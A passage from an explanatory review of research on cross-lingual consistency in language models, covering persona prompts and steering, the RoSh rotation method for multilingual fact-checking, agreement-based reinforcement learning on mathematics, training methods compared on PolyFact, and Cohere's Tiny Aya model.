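|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

The prompt did best in all three languages, although none of the Spanish changes was statistically significant. Steering also damaged answers that needed no correction. With vectors built from a stricter selection of pairs, the match with Spanish got worse for 234 ordinary facts and better for only 58. For Bulgarian, it got worse for 182 and better for 36. The prompt and the extra training barely changed the answers about ordinary facts.

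The persona prompt had a different side effect, shifting the model's choices toward the target culture. In everyday scenarios with one option typical of that culture and one typical of English-speaking countries, the unchanged model chose the target culture's option 32.7% of the time, compared with 86.0% with the prompt. That may suit a user who wants a German perspective, but not one who only wants a fact from German sources.

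The distances measure similarity rather than accuracy. Bringing English answers closer to Bulgarian ones is an improvement only if the Bulgarian answers are better.

### Rotating representations towards English

*Fair Fact-Checking* takes the opposite approach, bringing other languages closer to English, and checks the results against known facts. Its method, RoSh (for "rotation" and "shift"), is based on the finding that models often represent whether a claim is true without expressing it in their verdict. On Arabic claims, Llama-3B's verdicts separated true from false barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.523, but a simple classifier that used the model's internal representations of the same claims reached 0.871.

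For Arabic, RoSh works as follows:

1. Run 750 claims through the model in Arabic and English, and record its internal representation at the point where it gives a verdict.
2. Calculate the average representation in each language, μ_Arabic and μ_English, and subtract it from that language's representations.
3. Find the rotation, *R*, that brings the Arabic representations closest to those of the same claims in English.
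4. For each new Arabic claim, apply the shift and rotation before the model finishes its calculation:

new *h* = (*h* − μ_Arabic) × *R* + μ_English

The rows of *A* and *B* hold the centred Arabic and English representations. A standard matrix decomposition gives *A*ᵀ*B* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and the best rotation is *R* = *UV*ᵀ. The researchers apply this correction at up to three layers. They use the claims' truth labels to choose the layers, but not to calculate the rotation.

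An example shows why this can help. Suppose a model represents each claim as two numbers but uses only the first to judge whether the claim is true. In English, the first number is 2 for true claims and −2 for false ones, so the model separates them perfectly. In Arabic, the true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and the false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second number separates them, but the model doesn't use it. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), moves the true claim at (4, 7) to (−1, 2), and a quarter turn clockwise then moves it to (2, 1), which has the same first number as true claims in English.

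The table shows the AUC before and after the correction for three of the eight models.

| Language | Llama-3B | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-67B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (no correction) | 0.857 | 0.834 | 0.875 |
| German | 0.851 → 0.856 | 0.807 → 0.847 | 0.871 → 0.888 |
| Polish | 0.794 → 0.829 | 0.802 → 0.878 | 0.880 → 0.896 |
| Portuguese | 0.787 → 0.840 | 0.646 → 0.896 | 0.865 → 0.870 |
| Russian | 0.787 → 0.838 | 0.791 → 0.869 | 0.876 → 0.886 |
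| Chinese | 0.772 → 0.798 | 0.659 → 0.702 | 0.855 → 0.865 |
| Turkish | 0.669 → 0.798 | 0.639 → 0.795 | 0.820 → 0.815 |
| Arabic | 0.523 → 0.841 | 0.585 → 0.674 | 0.642 → 0.658 |

The program does not correct English claims, so English scores stay the same. Across all eight models, 51 of the 56 scores in other languages rose, and the largest drop was 0.005. The average gap with English shrank from 0.046 to 0.011. But DeepSeek-67B's low Arabic score hardly changed, so a large initial gap does not guarantee a large gain.

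Average accuracy outside English rose less than the change in AUC suggests, from 72.7% to 75.7%. Of the claims that a model judged correctly in English, the share it misjudged in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%.

Two controls make it likely that the rotation corrects a real mismatch between languages. The average AUC outside English fell from 0.820 to 0.621 when the researchers paired each claim with the English version of a different one, and to 0.786 when they allowed the calculation to stretch and squeeze the representations as well as rotate them. A pure rotation keeps all distances between representations the same, so it cannot destroy information about a claim.

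The main experiment covers only true-or-false verdicts. RoSh also requires the same claims in both languages, which may not exist for many low-resource languages. None of the eight tested languages is low-resource.

### Rewarding agreement on mathematics problems

Training can make a model more consistent without any correction at the time of use. Elhady and colleagues started with 1,000 English mathematics questions and had the model translate them into other languages itself. The model then answered each version 32 times. Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely, adjusted its weights using this reward:

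reward for an answer = log *q*(answer)

*q* is how often that answer occurs in a target set of the model's own answers. If the target is English, *q* is the answer's frequency among the English answers, with a minimum of 0.01 so the reward never becomes infinitely negative. If the target is pooled, *q* is the answer's average frequency across all languages. Neither version uses the correct answer.

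Suppose the model answers the orange problem with 23 in 90% of its English attempts and 24 in the other 10%. In Swahili, it answers 23 in 20% of attempts and 24 in 80%. If English is the target, a Swahili answer of 23 gets a reward of log 0.9, or about −0.11, and 24 gets log 0.1, or about −2.30. If the target pools the two languages, the frequencies are 55% and 45%, so the rewards are about −0.60 and −0.80. The reward is higher for 23 under both targets, but the difference is much larger when English is the target.

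Whether an English target helps or hurts depends on whether the English answers are better or worse than those in other languages. With a pooled target, the other languages can outweigh English. The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, a set of school-level word problems, for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Target for the reward | 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 33.1 | 44.2 |
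| Answers in the same language | 38.7 | 48.8 |
| English answers | 40.4 | 61.0 |
| Pooled answers | 40.9 | 59.6 |

Agreement between languages therefore helped the larger model much more than agreement within one language did, but the choice between an English and a pooled target made little difference. Elhady and colleagues prefer the pooled target because it does not depend on English being the strongest language.

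With the pooled target, a 14-billion-parameter version improved from 61.6% to 89.2% in German, from 37.6% to 65.6% in Bengali and from 40.4% to 49.6% in Swahili. English also rose, from 84.2% to 88.4%. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.2 points in Swahili, but with only 250 problems per language, a change that small could be due to chance. Gains were smaller on harder tests, and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points on PolyMath.

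### Four ways to train on facts

Models can rely less on reasoning to answer factual questions, so it is harder to improve their accuracy by making their answers agree across languages. Von Rad and colleagues compared four training methods on PolyFact, a collection of 58,807 facts with multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, which was trained on many languages, and OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mostly on English.

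Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the right answer to each question, making that answer more likely. DCO instead aligns the probabilities the model gives to the answers in different languages. CM-Align uses the model's English behavior as the standard for the other languages.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model answer a question several times and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. In von Rad's version, the model makes eight attempts, each with one answer in each of the 12 languages. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong option earns 0, and an answer that is not among the options loses half a point. An attempt with all 12 answers right earns a bonus point, for a total of 13, while one with 11 right answers and one wrong option earns 11. The method compares all the answers about a fact together, so it concentrates on facts where the answers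 differ.

The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B. The last two columns come from KLAR, a separate test in which the model writes its own answers.

| Training | PolyFact accuracy, higher-resource languages (%) | Right in all 12 languages (%) | Same wrong answer in all 12 (%) | KLAR, trained languages (%) | KLAR, other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
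| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.1 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 50.5 | 39.9 |
| DCO | 59.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 47.1 | 35.9 |
| CM-Align | 57.1 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 53.3 | 39.0 |
| GRPO | 59.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 57.1 | 44.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on new PolyFact questions, and DCO gave the largest gain in consistency. But DCO did not help the model write answers without multiple-choice options. GRPO improved these written answers most, even in languages not used in training. On OLMo, CM-Align improved them most, by 11.8 points in the trained languages compared with 8.4 for GRPO. Learning from English probably helps more when a model is much stronger in English than in any other language.

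All four methods slightly lowered Qwen's accuracy on Global-MMLU. In the lower-resource languages, the loss ranged from 0.5 points with DCO to 3.2 with CM-Align. Adding more parallel text also hurt performance. When von Rad and colleagues first trained Qwen on 235.5 million tokens of translated text, mostly from TED talks, its KLAR score fell by 8.8 points in the trained languages and 12.0 in the others.

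### How agreement can spread errors

A model can earn a high reward for agreement by giving the same wrong answer in every language. Suppose it answers the orange problem with 24 in most languages and gives the correct answer, 23, only in German. A pooled reward would push the German answers towards 24, making the model more consistent but less accurate.

On PolyFact, DCO increased agreement across languages on wrong answers as well as right ones. The share of facts that OLMo got right in all 12 languages rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, but the share with the same wrong answer in all 12 also rose, from 1.5% to 4.1%. More than a third of the added agreement in OLMo was on wrong answers, compared with about a sixth in Qwen. Overall accuracy still rose in both models, so DCO did more good than harm on this test. However, a bilingual user would find it harder to notice the remaining errors by comparing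 answers in two languages.

Rewarding correct answers reduces this risk. When two models were trained this way with GRPO, the share of facts for which each gave the same wrong answer in every language stayed about the same. But these rewards require an answer key, which Elhady and colleagues designed their method to work without.

### Building a more balanced model

Further training is limited by what a model has already learned, but a developer who trains a model from scratch can give smaller languages more weight throughout. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Cohere with 3.35 billion parameters and training data in 70 languages.

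They began with the tokenizer. Instead of sampling text only in proportion to the data available, they multiplied each language's data weight by a second weight for its group of languages with the same family and script:

share of language *i* = (data weight of *i* × group weight of *i*) / sum of these products for all languages

Suppose two languages have data weights of 90% and 10% and group weights of 25% and 75%. Multiplying each language's two weights gives 0.225 and 0.075, so the smaller language's share rises from 10% to 25%. The resulting tokenizer uses fewer tokens than those of similar models to encode text in scripts such as Khmer, Telugu and Gujarati.

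For post-training, the team translated requests into languages that lacked them and rewrote some to sound more natural or fit the local culture. Three larger models answered the requests, and the team then combined the best parts of their answers. English still had the largest share of this data, because some datasets existed only in English.

The table compares the general version of Tiny Aya with two models of similar size. The number in brackets is the standard deviation across languages, so a lower number means more even results.

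| Test | Tiny Aya | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, 66 languages | 86.9 (6.2) | 77.6 (24.9) | 81.1 (18.3) |
| Mathematics problems, 35 languages | 52.8 (11.7) | 55.4 (26.5) | 62.5 (26.7) |
| Global-MMLU, 42 languages | 44.9 (7.3) | 45.3 (6.6) | 54.8 (10.3) |

On open-ended requests, Tiny Aya was better and more even across languages, according to a model judge. In mathematics, its average accuracy was somewhat lower, but its results were much more even. It solved 39.2% of the problems in African languages, compared with 17.6% for Gemma 3 4B. On Global-MMLU, Gemma 3 4B was slightly more accurate and slightly more even than Tiny Aya, and Qwen3.5-4B was about ten points more accurate on average. For exam-style knowledge questions, a speaker of a smaller language may therefore do better with a more accurate but less even model.

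In an independent grammar test by Chen and Jumelet, Tiny Aya still did much better in high-resource languages. The version without post-training scored 97.6% in the languages with the most web text and 62.1% in those with the least. This 35.5-point gap is no smaller than those of much larger models from other developers. The lowest group includes languages that Tiny Aya does not cover, which makes the comparison harsh. But it also averaged only 74.1% in the next group up, which includes Welsh and Gujarati, two languages it does cover.

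Tiny Aya lost less in post-training than the other models did. Averaged over the languages, its above-chance score fell by 1.4%, compared with 30.9% for the largest Gemma 4 model. Chen and Jumelet could not tell which part of the training made the difference, because developers do not publish enough detail about their methods.
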